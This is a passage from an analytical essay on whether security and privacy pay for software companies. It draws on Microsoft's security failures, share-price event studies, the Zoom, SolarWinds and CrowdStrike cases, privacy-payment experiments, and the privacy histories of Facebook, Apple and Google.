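In prepared testimony to Congress that June, Smith accepted responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for every issue in the board's report, according to WFDD's *Whistleblower tells ProPublica about Microsoft's cybersecurity lapses*. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees who faced a choice between security and another priority to "do security", repeating the instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

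Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the board reported. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on whether the company met its security milestones. This addressed a real problem, since former employees told ProPublica that product managers' pay had depended on releasing new features and that nobody in the cloud division was promoted for fixing security bugs. But the promise covered only the senior leadership team, and Harris had been arguing with people well below that level.

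Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft had also set up a security council and named 13 deputy security chiefs, each responsible for part of the business. By April 2025, Microsoft's security work had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). That is more than 50 times the labor of the planned month-long halt in 2002. Joyce, a member of the board that had criticized Microsoft, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) with significant effort to replace outdated systems.

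All of this measures effort, and the attacks continued. In July 2025 hackers broke into SharePoint, a Microsoft product for sharing documents, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft's July 8 patch had only partly fixed the flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025), and the company issued an emergency update on July 20. By then the hackers had got into federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies. The nuclear weapons agency was again among the victims. A security firm scanned 23,000 SharePoint servers and found more than 400 compromised systems, according to S&P Global.

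The news from 2026 is mixed. In September Microsoft's leaders told Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, that their overhaul was producing results. In November the company admitted to a breach of Entra, its login and identity service. According to Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*, the breach exposed administrators' email addresses and customer account information, which criminals could use to write more convincing fraudulent emails. In December Microsoft warned that attackers were exploiting a new flaw in its Exchange email software. The flaw let them read a victim's messages or send mail in the victim's name, according to Arghire (2026) in *Microsoft Warns of Exploited Exchange Zero-Day*.

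Hackers attack Microsoft so often partly because many people use its products, so a list of incidents can't show whether its security is getting better or worse. Still, the list makes it hard to believe that the 2024 program has solved the problem.

### Why customers stayed

In the 2010s, as in 2001, Microsoft dominated office software and was trying to win a new market in which customers had to trust it. The new market was a reason to fix security in 2001, but by Harris's account it later became one to keep quiet.

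One difference is that everyone noticed the worms, whereas a flaw in a login system is invisible until somebody exploits it, and may be hard to see even then. A second login prompt, however, annoys every worker every morning. Okta's customers had to put up with that prompt and Microsoft's didn't, so customers who compared the two products would have noticed the convenience of Microsoft's and missed the danger. When the attack came, it was named after another company, SolarWinds, although nearly a third of the victims had never used its software.

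Customers also found it harder to leave. A business could replace IIS with Apache and keep most of its other Microsoft software. Microsoft's login system, however, connected to almost every program a business used, and customers who bought it tended to adopt Microsoft's other cloud services. Nick DiCola, a former boss of Harris's, told ProPublica that the company felt it had to do whatever it took to win new markets because "customers tend to buy that product forever". Because customers were so unlikely to switch, Microsoft had more to gain from winning them quickly than from taking care over security.

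Microsoft had also begun charging separately for some kinds of security. The State Department discovered the 2023 break-in because it paid extra for a detailed log of who had opened its mail. British victims hadn't bought the log, which made it harder for their government's investigators to check what Microsoft told them. After SolarWinds, Microsoft developed an efficient way to detect the effects of forged passes and sold it as part of an add-on. When a senator asked what Microsoft had done about the flaw before the attack, Smith listed steps customers could have taken, two of which involved security products that Microsoft sells. The Cyber Safety Review Board said charging extra for security logs should stop, and noted that Microsoft had recently changed its practice.

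A company that sells security separately earns less from the add-on whenever it builds the same protection into the basic product, though there is no evidence that Microsoft left flaws in place in order to sell protection against them. Selling security is still a priority for Microsoft. *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (PYMNTS, July 2026) relayed a report that the company was developing more AI security tools, partly to capture money that customers were spending with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new security chief's reorganization also led to several hundred layoffs.

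Microsoft eventually won a share of the Pentagon's cloud business, alongside Amazon, Google and Oracle. ProPublica calculated that Microsoft's share price rose 106% between the disclosure of the SolarWinds attack in December 2020 and June 2024, largely because of its cloud and AI products. Microsoft reported that revenue from Azure, its main cloud service, grew 34% to more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025.

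Azure might have grown even faster with a better security record, and the hacks' cost can't be worked out from Microsoft's share price, which has risen over several years for other reasons. But if customers did punish Microsoft, the effect was too small to stand out against Azure's growth. Duo's *CSRB Microsoft should refocus on security after cloud intrusion* quotes Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security employee who sat on the review board but took no part in this case, as saying that the company takes "hit after hit" and keeps coming back.

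Some failures may even have helped Microsoft sell its cloud services. The SharePoint attacks affected only servers that customers ran themselves. The US Energy Department said its use of the cloud had helped limit the damage to a few systems, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization. Other customers could reasonably have concluded that they could avoid the next such attack by moving their documents to Microsoft's own servers.

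## Do software companies lose business when their security fails?

Microsoft's customers had unusually strong reasons to stay, so other software companies may lose more business when their security fails. One way to test this is to measure how their share prices react to news of a flaw.

### What investors expect

*Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) was one of the first event studies of software makers. Telang and Wattal collected 146 reports of security flaws in the products of 18 listed companies, dating from January 1999 to May 2004, from newspapers, newswires, a technology news site and CERT, an American center that publishes warnings about software flaws. They used each company's share movements relative to the Nasdaq index over 160 earlier trading days to predict its return on the day of the report, then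 compared that prediction with the actual return.

On average, the shares did 0.63% worse than predicted. They fell short in 64% of cases, so a few extreme losses can't explain the average. Because the companies were large, the average loss in market value was $860 million.

Companies with no patch ready lost 0.83 percentage points more than companies that had one. Losses were 0.76 points larger for flaws that could let an intruder steal information than for flaws that could only disrupt a service, and 0.6 points larger for severe flaws than for milder ones, though the evidence for these two differences is weaker. When a patch was ready, the average fall was 0.37%, too small to distinguish from chance. Telang and Wattal give the share of flaws with a patch as 24% in one place and 76% in another, but only 76% fits their overall average, so most of these flaws probably had a patch.

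Telang and Wattal found no clear difference between how share prices reacted to flaws found by the company and to those found by outsiders. They concluded from this that companies may do better to keep quiet about flaws and fix them in routine updates. Investors can react only to flaws they hear about, so the fear of a falling share price gives companies a reason to hide flaws as well as to prevent them.

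It is also unclear whether the loss lasted. Over three days instead of one, the average fall was 0.47%, which could easily be chance. Other news moves share prices too, so the effect of one report is harder to pick out over a longer period.

Even if the loss is permanent, avoiding it may not repay a large security budget. For a company worth $1 billion, 0.63% is $6.3 million, so a security program costing $20 million a year would have to prevent more than three newsworthy flaws every year to pay for itself this way. Apart from Microsoft, the companies in the sample averaged fewer than one report of such a flaw a year. The case is stronger for a much larger company, because 0.63% of $100 billion is $630 million. But Microsoft, the subject of 46% of the reports, lost only 0.28% on average, and that result could also be due to chance.

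Telang and Wattal's explanation is that a software maker pays to write the patch but bears only a fraction of what the flaw costs its customers. That fraction depends on how willing customers are to punish the company and how much competition it faces. License agreements keep the fraction low by limiting what customers can claim.

Companies seem to lose somewhat more when hackers break into their own systems, though the early studies disagreed. Of four that Telang and Wattal list, two found average falls in share price of 2.1% and 0.73%, and the other two found no statistically significant effect. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found that the average fall after a data breach was less than 0.3%, with a few catastrophic exceptions. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021)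 found that the losses were concentrated in attacks that exposed customers' financial information. In those cases shareholders lost much more than the attack's direct costs, and sales grew more slowly at large companies and retailers. So there is a reputational penalty, but it seems to occur only when customers recognize that the attack harmed them.

### Does competition make companies fix flaws faster?

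If customers leave companies that are careless about security, security should be better where customers have more alternatives. Economists have tested this by measuring how long companies take to release a patch after learning of a flaw.

Several companies' products often contain the same security flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies patched flaws that affected many direct rivals and flaws that affected few. Companies patched faster when more rivals shared the flaw. They also patched faster when the flaw affected companies in other markets that weren't competing for the same customers.

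An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), reports that competition for customers brought a patch forward by about 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by another 24. That threat exists because the first company to publish a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against everyone who hasn't fixed it.

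By contrast, Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, used data from 2009 to 2018 and found that web browser makers could respond faster to security flaws when fewer companies held more of the market. The effect weakened when one company became too dominant. A draft, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), covered 586 flaws from 2007 to 2016 and put the average time to patch at 100 days. Patches arrived about five days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor.

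Jo's explanation begins with the price, which is zero. A browser maker can't charge extra for security, or make up for poor security with a discount. It earns money from advertising when people use its browser to search the web, so it has to attract users through quality. Jo's model treats security as the only quality that matters, and gives each company's investment in it as:

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

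Here n is the number of browser makers, B is the share of users who will never switch, a is the revenue from each user, and φ reflects how expensive security is. If everyone is willing to switch, one of four equal browsers gains about 1.8% of all users by improving its security by 10%. One of eight equal browsers gains only 1.1% from the same improvement at the same cost. In the model, each of four companies therefore invests about 31% more than each of eight would. A monopolist invests nothing because its users have no alternative. Users who will never switch also weaken every company's incentive to invest.

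The model assumes that users can tell which browser is safer, which is doubtful. The data are also limited, because three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The number of competitors always changed for all browsers at once, so something else that changed in the same years might explain the result. The finding about dominance was statistically significant under only one of the two methods in the draft.

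Both results may be right, because the researchers counted competitors differently. Arora and colleagues counted companies that had the same flaw at the same time. When one of them patches, customers can see which of the others are slow. Jo counted all the significant browsers, whether or not they shared a flaw, so there was often no faster rival to compare with. This suggests that the number of rivals matters less than whether customers can compare how quickly they patch.

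Publicity might matter more than the number of competitors. In Jo's draft, companies patched about 50 days faster when the flaw became public on schedule, ten times the effect of having one fewer competitor. But the research programs that supplied the data could publish a flaw once its patch was out, so some of the faster patches may have caused the prompt publicity.

A company can also patch quickly and still release insecure software. *Sell First, Fix Later*, which explained why software companies rush to market, also compared a monopolist with two competing companies. In its model, the competitor whose product customers value more releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on patches. So competition could lead companies to fix flaws faster but also to release software with more of them.

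### What customers did after four famous failures

Share prices and patching times are indirect evidence of what customers do. Four well-known failures show it more directly.

**Zoom's** failure was the easiest for users to see. By the company's count, daily participants in its video meetings rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Strangers began breaking into lessons and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography. It also emerged that Zoom held keys that could unlock meetings, so what it called "end-to-end encryption" was not end-to-end. New York City's schools, SpaceX and Taiwan's government banned it.

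On April 1, 2020, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that the company would stop work on new features for 90 days and move its engineers to security and privacy. Zoom also turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default, and New York's schools allowed Zoom again in May. The company's revenue for the year ending in January 2021 was $2.65 billion, more than four times the previous year's.

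Zoom's feature freeze was a sacrifice, because it came while Microsoft and Google were improving their meeting software. It probably helped Zoom keep customers who could have left in minutes. But the pandemic increased demand so much that Zoom might have grown enormously without the freeze. Like Microsoft in 2002, Zoom was also repairing a bad reputation, so its success doesn't show that extra safety pays.

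**SolarWinds** makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In the 2020 attack, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an Orion update, which about 18,000 customers installed. The hackers then broke into a much smaller number of those customers. SolarWinds' shares lost about 40% of their value within a week of the news, far more than the average losses in the event studies.

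Customers reacted much less than investors. The company reported that its renewal rate for maintenance contracts fell from a little over 90% to 88% in 2021. Revenue stayed near $720 million in 2021 and 2022, then grew to almost $800 million in 2024. Replacing Orion means reconnecting every device it monitors, and customers had no guarantee that hackers would leave its replacement alone.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. By then Turn/River Capital, a private equity firm, had bought SolarWinds for about $4.4 billion. The stock market had valued the company at over $7 billion before the attack, but that included N-able, a large business that SolarWinds spun off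 in 2021, so the difference doesn't measure what the attack cost.

**CrowdStrike** sells software that protects computers from hackers. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. This was a reliability failure rather than a breach. Within hours, it was widely known that CrowdStrike was at fault. Its shares fell from $343 to $218 in two weeks, a drop of more than a third.

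After the outage, CrowdStrike reported that it kept 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, a decline of less than half a percentage point. Many customers had contracts lasting several years, and the company offered extra products and more flexible terms to keep them, so the figure overstates their loyalty. The damage is easier to see in new business. In the quarter to October 2024, CrowdStrike added $153 million of annual subscription revenue, compared with $223 million a year earlier. Revenue for the full year still rose 29%, and by early 2025 the share price had passed its level before the outage.

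Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it put at $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead. CrowdStrike's lawyers have argued that the contract limits its liability to less than $10 million. If they are right, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2% of the loss Delta claims.

**23andMe**, which sold DNA tests to the public, is the only one of the four that went bankrupt. In 2023 hackers got into about 14,000 accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites. They then used a feature for finding relatives to collect information about 6.9 million people, most of whom had done nothing careless with their passwords. The hackers offered lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish or Chinese ancestry for sale. 23andMe agreed to a $30 million settlement in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

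23andMe was already in serious trouble before the breach. It lost $312 million in the year to March 2023, and its shares had fallen by about 90% since it joined the stock market in 2021. People need only one DNA test, so the company had to keep finding new customers, and its attempts to sell subscriptions and develop drugs hadn't made it profitable. An exclusive research deal with the drug company GSK had also ended in July 2023. The breach added legal bills and probably put off some buyers, but the company might well have failed without it.

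Existing customers could do little to punish 23andMe because they had already paid. They could ask it to delete their data, and about 1.9 million of roughly 15 million had done so by June 2025. Many of these requests came after the bankruptcy filing, when customers learned that the company might sell their genetic data. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought most of the business for $305 million.

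### Why it matters how easily customers can leave

CrowdStrike's outage was at least as visible as Zoom's intruders and did far more immediate damage, yet far fewer customers left. The most likely reason is that a school can change its meeting software in an afternoon, whereas an airline has to replace CrowdStrike's software on every computer it owns. Visible harm seems to make customers angry, but whether they leave depends more on how hard it is to switch. Zoom's large customers left before negotiating, and Zoom changed its product within days. Most of CrowdStrike's and SolarWinds' customers complained but renewed their contracts.

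Four cases can't establish whether software companies lose business when their security fails, particularly when the pandemic affected one and another company was already failing. They are also the wrong sample for estimating how often customers leave, because well-known cases tend to involve large companies, which have the money to survive a bad year. A small supplier that loses its customers after a breach may close without making the news.

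The Dutch company DigiNotar did collapse after its security failed. It issued certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In 2011 a hacker used its systems to create false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, which made its certificates almost useless, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Ordinary internet users had probably never heard of DigiNotar and could not have judged its security, but the browser makers could, and they needed only a software update to drop it.

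## Has privacy lasted as a selling point?

Privacy, meaning limits on what a company learns about people and does with the information, is at least as hard for ordinary users to judge as security. Serious security failures often become public eventually, but a company can track people across the internet for years without their noticing. It has a reason to do so, because what it learns helps it sell advertising.

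Facebook, Apple and Google have offered privacy as a reason to trust their products. This is profitable only if people want privacy enough to give something up for it. Most people say in surveys that they care about privacy, but experiments with real purchases have had mixed results.

### Do people pay for privacy?

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, gave 48 people in Pittsburgh $45 each to buy batteries and a vibrator online with their own credit cards, and let them keep the change. A search engine listed the cheapest shop first. Each of the next three shops had a better privacy policy than the one before and charged about 25 cents more. A third of the participants saw privacy ratings of up to four green boxes beside the shops. Another third saw the same boxes, but the researchers told them the boxes rated accessibility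 for people with poor sight. The rest saw no boxes.

People who saw the privacy ratings paid on average 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator than people who saw no boxes, or about 4% extra. Without any ratings, at least 80% bought each item from the cheapest shop. Boxes labelled as accessibility ratings made no clear difference, so the boxes alone didn't attract shoppers. In the version published in 2011, 47.4% of those who saw privacy ratings bought their batteries from the most private shop, compared with 5.6% of those who saw none, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011).

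These shoppers were more likely than most to pay for privacy. The researchers had screened out people who worried little about it, and had pointed out the ratings in the instructions. The most private of the first four shops charged only about 75 cents more than the cheapest, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have paid $5 more.

In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) found much less interest. They invited 225 students in Berlin to buy a DVD from one of two online shops, and 74 did. One shop asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, the other for their year of birth and favorite color. When the shop that asked about income was one euro cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When both charged the same, 15 chose the shop that asked about income and 17 chose the other.

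Three-quarters of the students said they had a very strong interest in data protection. When prices were equal, 13 people who had just bought from the shop that asked about income rated its privacy practices. All 13 were dissatisfied, yet they had chosen that shop when they could have bought the same DVD elsewhere for the same price.

Small rewards can also persuade people to give up someone else's privacy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2017, with thousands of MIT students who were receiving digital wallets. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students free pizza in return. Students offered pizza were much less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses. The order of the wallets on the list also affected which one students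 picked, often against their stated views on privacy, and giving them more information about the wallets didn't help.

These results may conflict partly because privacy was more visible in some studies than in others. In Pittsburgh, shoppers saw a rating that showed which site was better and by how much. In Berlin, buyers could see what information each shop requested, but nobody mentioned privacy or rated the shops. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because the MIT students ignored plain information. A simple comparison at the moment of choice seems to help, as does a low price. In a later study that Preibusch described on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, more than 80% of consumers chose the company that collected less information when doing so cost nothing.

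The "privacy paradox" is researchers' name for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) rejects the name. One reason to agree is that people rarely know what will happen to their data, so they may refuse to pay for a vague promise even if they care about privacy. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment that removed this uncertainty by offering people a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Users of a personalized AI service were willing to pay more for the label than the protection was worth in money, though few companies could honestly offer such a guarantee.

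People also value privacy more when they already have it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in a shopping mall with two gift cards, an anonymous one worth $10 and one worth $12 that recorded what its owner bought. Of the people who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, but only 9.7% of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. A company may therefore annoy many customers by taking privacy away, even if adding it won few.

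### Did Apple's privacy labels change what people downloaded?

In December 2020 Apple began requiring every app in its store to carry a label listing the data it collects and what it does with them. Android phones had no such labels at first, so *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) compares the iPhone and Android versions of the 10,000 most downloaded apps. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue from purchases and subscriptions fell by 15%.

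The drop in downloads was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked people across other companies' products as for apps that didn't. The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no clear drop. Popular, well-established apps lost fewer downloads, probably because users couldn't easily find a substitute. *App Privacy Label Disclosure and Demand* (2022) also found that demand fell when a label disclosed that an app collected more sensitive information.

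These effects are surprisingly large for a label that many people never see. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) points out that Apple puts the labels well down the app's page, doesn't check them and gives users no way to compare apps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, interviewed 24 iPhone users and found that they misunderstood the labels. Some of the drop may therefore have another cause that affected only iPhones, such as the limits on tracking that Apple was about to introduce. Bian and colleagues also found that shares in companies with apps did 6% to 8% worse than expected over the six months after their labels appeared, but for many of these companies that period included the start of the tracking limits.

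Still, the studies suggest that many people avoid apps that collect a lot of data if they learn about the collection in time and have an alternative. Facebook's early users met both conditions.

### Facebook's promise

In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, argues that Facebook won its market partly by promising privacy and broke the promise once users had no alternative. She begins with MySpace, the largest social network when Facebook started in 2004. Both were free, so they had to compete on quality. Anyone could join MySpace, and by default anyone could read a member's profile. Facebook admitted only people with a university email address and showed their profiles only to classmates and friends.

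Facebook also promised in its 2004 privacy policy, "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer to recognize it later. At the time, the press was blaming MySpace's openness for sexual assaults and suicides. In 2006 MySpace had 100 million users and Facebook had 12 million. Two years later MySpace had stopped growing, while Facebook was adding half a million users a day.

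Facebook first tried to follow people outside its own site in November 2007, with a product called Beacon. If someone rented a film from Blockbuster's website, for example, Beacon could announce it to their friends on Facebook. A box on the screen let them refuse. But Stefan Berteau, a security researcher, discovered that Facebook received the information even when they refused. Hours earlier, a Facebook executive had told *The New York Times* that it didn't. Users protested, and Facebook made Beacon optional and later closed it.

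In 2010 Facebook offered other websites its Like button, and more than 50,000 sites installed it or similar tools within a week. The button's code made each reader's browser fetch the button from Facebook whenever a page loaded, so Facebook could learn that someone was reading, say, an article about bankruptcy, even if they didn't click the button. Facebook said for years that it didn't use this information for advertising.

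Facebook had also let its users vote on changes to its privacy policy. In 2012 it proposed to end the votes, and 88% of voters opposed the change. But the result was binding only if 30% of users, over 300 million people, took part, and only about 589,000 did. In June 2014, the month Google announced the closure of its social network Orkut, Facebook said it would start using people's browsing on other sites to choose advertisements for them.

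BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* calls this history "selective, although not inaccurate". Srinivasan acknowledges that Facebook's design, its insistence on real names and its start in colleges also attracted users. Nobody can say how much of its growth came from privacy. MySpace promoted better privacy controls of its own in 2010, but they didn't stop its decline.

Facebook may have broken its promise not to track people when it did because the promise had become expensive, as well as because its rivals had gone. In 2004 it had few advertisers and no code on other companies' websites, so the promise cost it little. It went public in 2012, and its new shareholders expected it to earn more from advertising. By 2014 the Like button was on millions of sites, and keeping the promise meant giving up a great deal of money.

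In November 2025 a US judge, James Boasberg, rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Facebook's parent company, Meta, has an illegal monopoly. The ruling doesn't settle the argument about 2014. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted, the commission lost because it couldn't prove that Meta has a monopoly now, whatever power it had when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. As evidence that Meta's apps had become worse, the commission cited more advertisements, fewer posts from friends and users' lower opinion of the company, rather than tracking. Boasberg concluded that the apps had improved. The commission appealed in January 2026.

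Some of the trial evidence, however, casts doubt on how much users would ever have done to protect their privacy. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Meta's surveys recorded the biggest fall in users' opinion of the company in its history. Yet Meta found no consistent effect of such opinions on how much people used Facebook or how much it earned from advertising. Meta also presented evidence that almost nobody would pay for a version without advertisements.

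If the loss of rivals had been the main reason for the loss of privacy, TikTok's rise should have brought some privacy back. By 2025, Meta's apps had only about 30% of the time Americans spent on the leading social apps, including YouTube. But competition protects privacy only if at least one competitor offers it. TikTok and YouTube also use data about their viewers to choose videos and sell advertisements, so neither put much pressure on Meta to collect less. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in most countries.

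### Why Apple could afford to limit tracking

Apple earns most of its money from devices. iPhones brought in about half of its $416 billion in revenue in the year to September 2025. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, has often based the company's privacy promise on this, arguing that a company that sells phones doesn't need to build profiles of its customers for advertisers.

The company's boldest step was App Tracking Transparency, which it introduced in April 2021. It works as follows:

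1. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a long code that different apps can use to recognize the same phone. Before the change, apps could read it unless the owner had found the setting that stopped them.
2. An app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites now has to show a box asking for permission. The choices are "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow".
3. If the person refuses, the iPhone gives the app a row of zeros instead of the code. Apple's rules also forbid the app to recognize people by other means, such as their email address, but Apple can't easily check what a company does on its own servers.
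4. Advertisers can still get reports from Apple's own system on how many people installed an app after seeing an advertisement. The reports arrive late and don't identify anyone.

Suppose someone sees an advertisement for running shoes on Instagram and buys a pair in the shop's app. Before the change, the shop's app could send Meta the code and report the sale. Meta could match the code to the person, tell the shop that the advertisement had worked, and look for similar people to show it to. If the buyer refuses tracking, that match becomes much harder, and the shop has less reason to pay Meta's price.

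In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in sales that year, roughly 8% of the revenue it would otherwise have had. Meta had an interest in blaming Apple at a time when TikTok was taking its users' attention. Its shares fell by 26% the next day, but it had also reported weak user growth and a disappointing forecast. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022, for the first time. Meta then rebuilt its advertising system to rely more on AI and less on tracking individuals, and revenue reached about $201 billion in 2025.

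Apple gave up much less than Meta, and it may have gained. Its definition of tracking covers only combining data from different companies, so Apple can choose advertisements in its own store based on what people do there without displaying the same box. It asks for permission separately, in gentler words. Branch, a company that measures advertising, found that Apple's share of iPhone app downloads from advertisements rose from 17% to 58% in the year around the change. Developers who earned less from advertising also had more reason to charge for subscriptions, on which Apple takes a commission of up to 30%.

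European competition authorities have objected to this double standard. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. Both complained that Apple's box didn't satisfy European privacy law, so other companies had to ask their users for permission a second time, while Apple didn't have to put its own users through the same process. Neither objected to the aim of protecting privacy. Germany's authority reached a similar preliminary view and in December 2025 began consulting on changes Apple had offered. Apple had warned in October that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe.

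The fines were small for Apple, which takes in €150 million in less than four hours. Despite the authorities' criticism, the protection has some value, since millions of people have used the box to refuse tracking. But App Tracking Transparency is weak evidence that a company will bear a cost to protect privacy, because Apple's rivals bore most of it.

### Where Apple gave way

Apple has backed down when privacy threatened its sales or brought it into conflict with a government. Chinese law required companies to keep Chinese customers' data in the country, so in 2018 Apple moved their iCloud data, such as photos and backups, to servers run by a company that the provincial government of Guizhou owns. It also began storing the encryption keys in China, where the authorities could legally demand access. Apple could have stopped offering iCloud there, but China accounted for about a fifth of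 its sales.

In Britain, Apple gave up a feature instead of weakening it. In 2022 it had begun offering optional encryption that keeps everyone except the customer, even Apple, from reading most of the customer's iCloud data, after reportedly dropping an earlier plan for encrypted backups because the FBI objected. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into the encrypted data, according to press reports. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that February and challenged the order. US officials announced in August that Britain had dropped its demand, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued another, limited to British users.

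Apple made these decisions under legal pressure, so they don't show that privacy failed to sell. Apple also deserves some credit in the British case for refusing to build a backdoor that might have endangered customers everywhere. But giving up an optional feature in Britain risked far less revenue than defying the Chinese government would have.

Apple's privacy advertising is harder to reconcile with the roughly $20 billion that Google paid the company in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. Apple limits some of Google's tracking in Safari, but it also takes a share of what Google earns from showing ads to Apple's customers.

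### Google's attempt to replace the cookie

Google had a harder problem than Apple, because it makes the most popular browser, Chrome, and gets most of its revenue from advertising. The cookies at issue were third-party cookies, which belong to a company other than the site's owner. If a newspaper and a shoe shop both carry code from the same advertising company on their sites, the company can use its cookie to recognize a newspaper reader who looked at shoes an hour earlier.

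By early 2020 Safari was blocking third-party cookies, and Firefox was blocking those from known trackers. That January Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. But Google had reason to be cautious, because disabling the cookies in its 2019 test had cut the advertising revenue of 500 large publishers by an average of 52%.

Google's answer was the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to let advertisers reach likely customers without following each of them. With one tool, Topics, Chrome worked out a person's main interests each week, such as fitness or travel, from the sites they visited, and gave advertisers a few of those interests instead of a list of sites. Another tool used the person's own device to store a record that they had looked at, for example, a pair of shoes, and to run the auction for ad space.

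Advertisers and publishers complained that the tools were slow and would lose them money. In 2024 the advertising company Criteo estimated that publishers would lose about 60% of their advertising revenue from Chrome if Google replaced third-party cookies with the tools as they stood. Criteo relied heavily on those cookies, so it had an interest in the result, but Google's own test had also pointed to large losses without a replacement for them. Privacy campaigners objected too, because Chrome would still sort people by their interests for advertisers.

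The most powerful objection came from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which began investigating in January 2021. Google knows what people search for and what they watch on YouTube without third-party cookies, so removing the cookies could have hurt its competitors more than Google. In 2022 Google made legally binding promises not to design the new system in its own favor, and to wait for the authority to consider any remaining concerns before removing the cookies.

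Google postponed removing the cookies three times. In July 2024 it said it would instead let users choose whether to block them, and in April 2025 it dropped its plan for a new prompt offering that choice. Users who wanted to block the cookies still had to find the setting themselves. That October Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox tools, saying that few companies had adopted them, and the British authority released Google from its promises.

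Protecting revenue does not fully explain why Google abandoned privacy. Only about $30 billion of its $265 billion in advertising revenue in 2024 came from advertisements on other companies' sites and apps, so it might have profited from a change that hurt its competitors more. The regulator's job was to prevent Google from gaining that advantage. A version of the change that treated everyone fairly offered Google much less and would still have cost publishers money.

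Chrome's users gave Google little reason to keep trying to phase out third-party cookies. Chrome kept about two-thirds of the world's browsing even though Safari and Firefox had offered stronger protection for years, and switching to Firefox is free and takes a few minutes. Most people can't see a third-party cookie, and blocking one makes no obvious difference to the page they are reading.

### Does privacy last only where it suits the source of revenue?

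The three histories fit this explanation well. Facebook gave up its promise when tracking became valuable, Apple kept a limit that mostly cost other companies money, and Google dropped its plan when it could no longer hope to gain much from it. But a company's source of revenue can change, and an advertising business can sometimes find a way to earn money without the data it has promised not to use.

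DuckDuckGo, a search engine founded in 2008, is the clearest case. It chooses advertisements by what someone has just searched for, so a search for running shoes brings up shoe shops without any record of who is searching. The company says it has been profitable since 2014. It has kept its privacy promise while competing with Google, which collects far more data, and no law forced it to. That passes the test for a safety practice that pays, although it costs DuckDuckGo less than it would cost a company whose advertising depended on profiles. DuckDuckGo also has only about 1% of the world's searches, and Google hasn't copied it, so privacy can evidently support a niche business without changing how the largest company behaves.

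WhatsApp is an apparent exception, because Meta has kept the end-to-end encryption that prevents it from reading people's personal messages, but Meta has also found ways to make money from the app without reading them. Users care about this privacy. When WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy in January 2021, many wrongly feared that Meta would read their messages, and millions downloaded its rivals Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp delayed the policy by three months and ran advertisements about its encryption. Meta makes money from WhatsApp by charging businesses to contact their customers and, since 2025, by showing advertisements in a separate part of the app.

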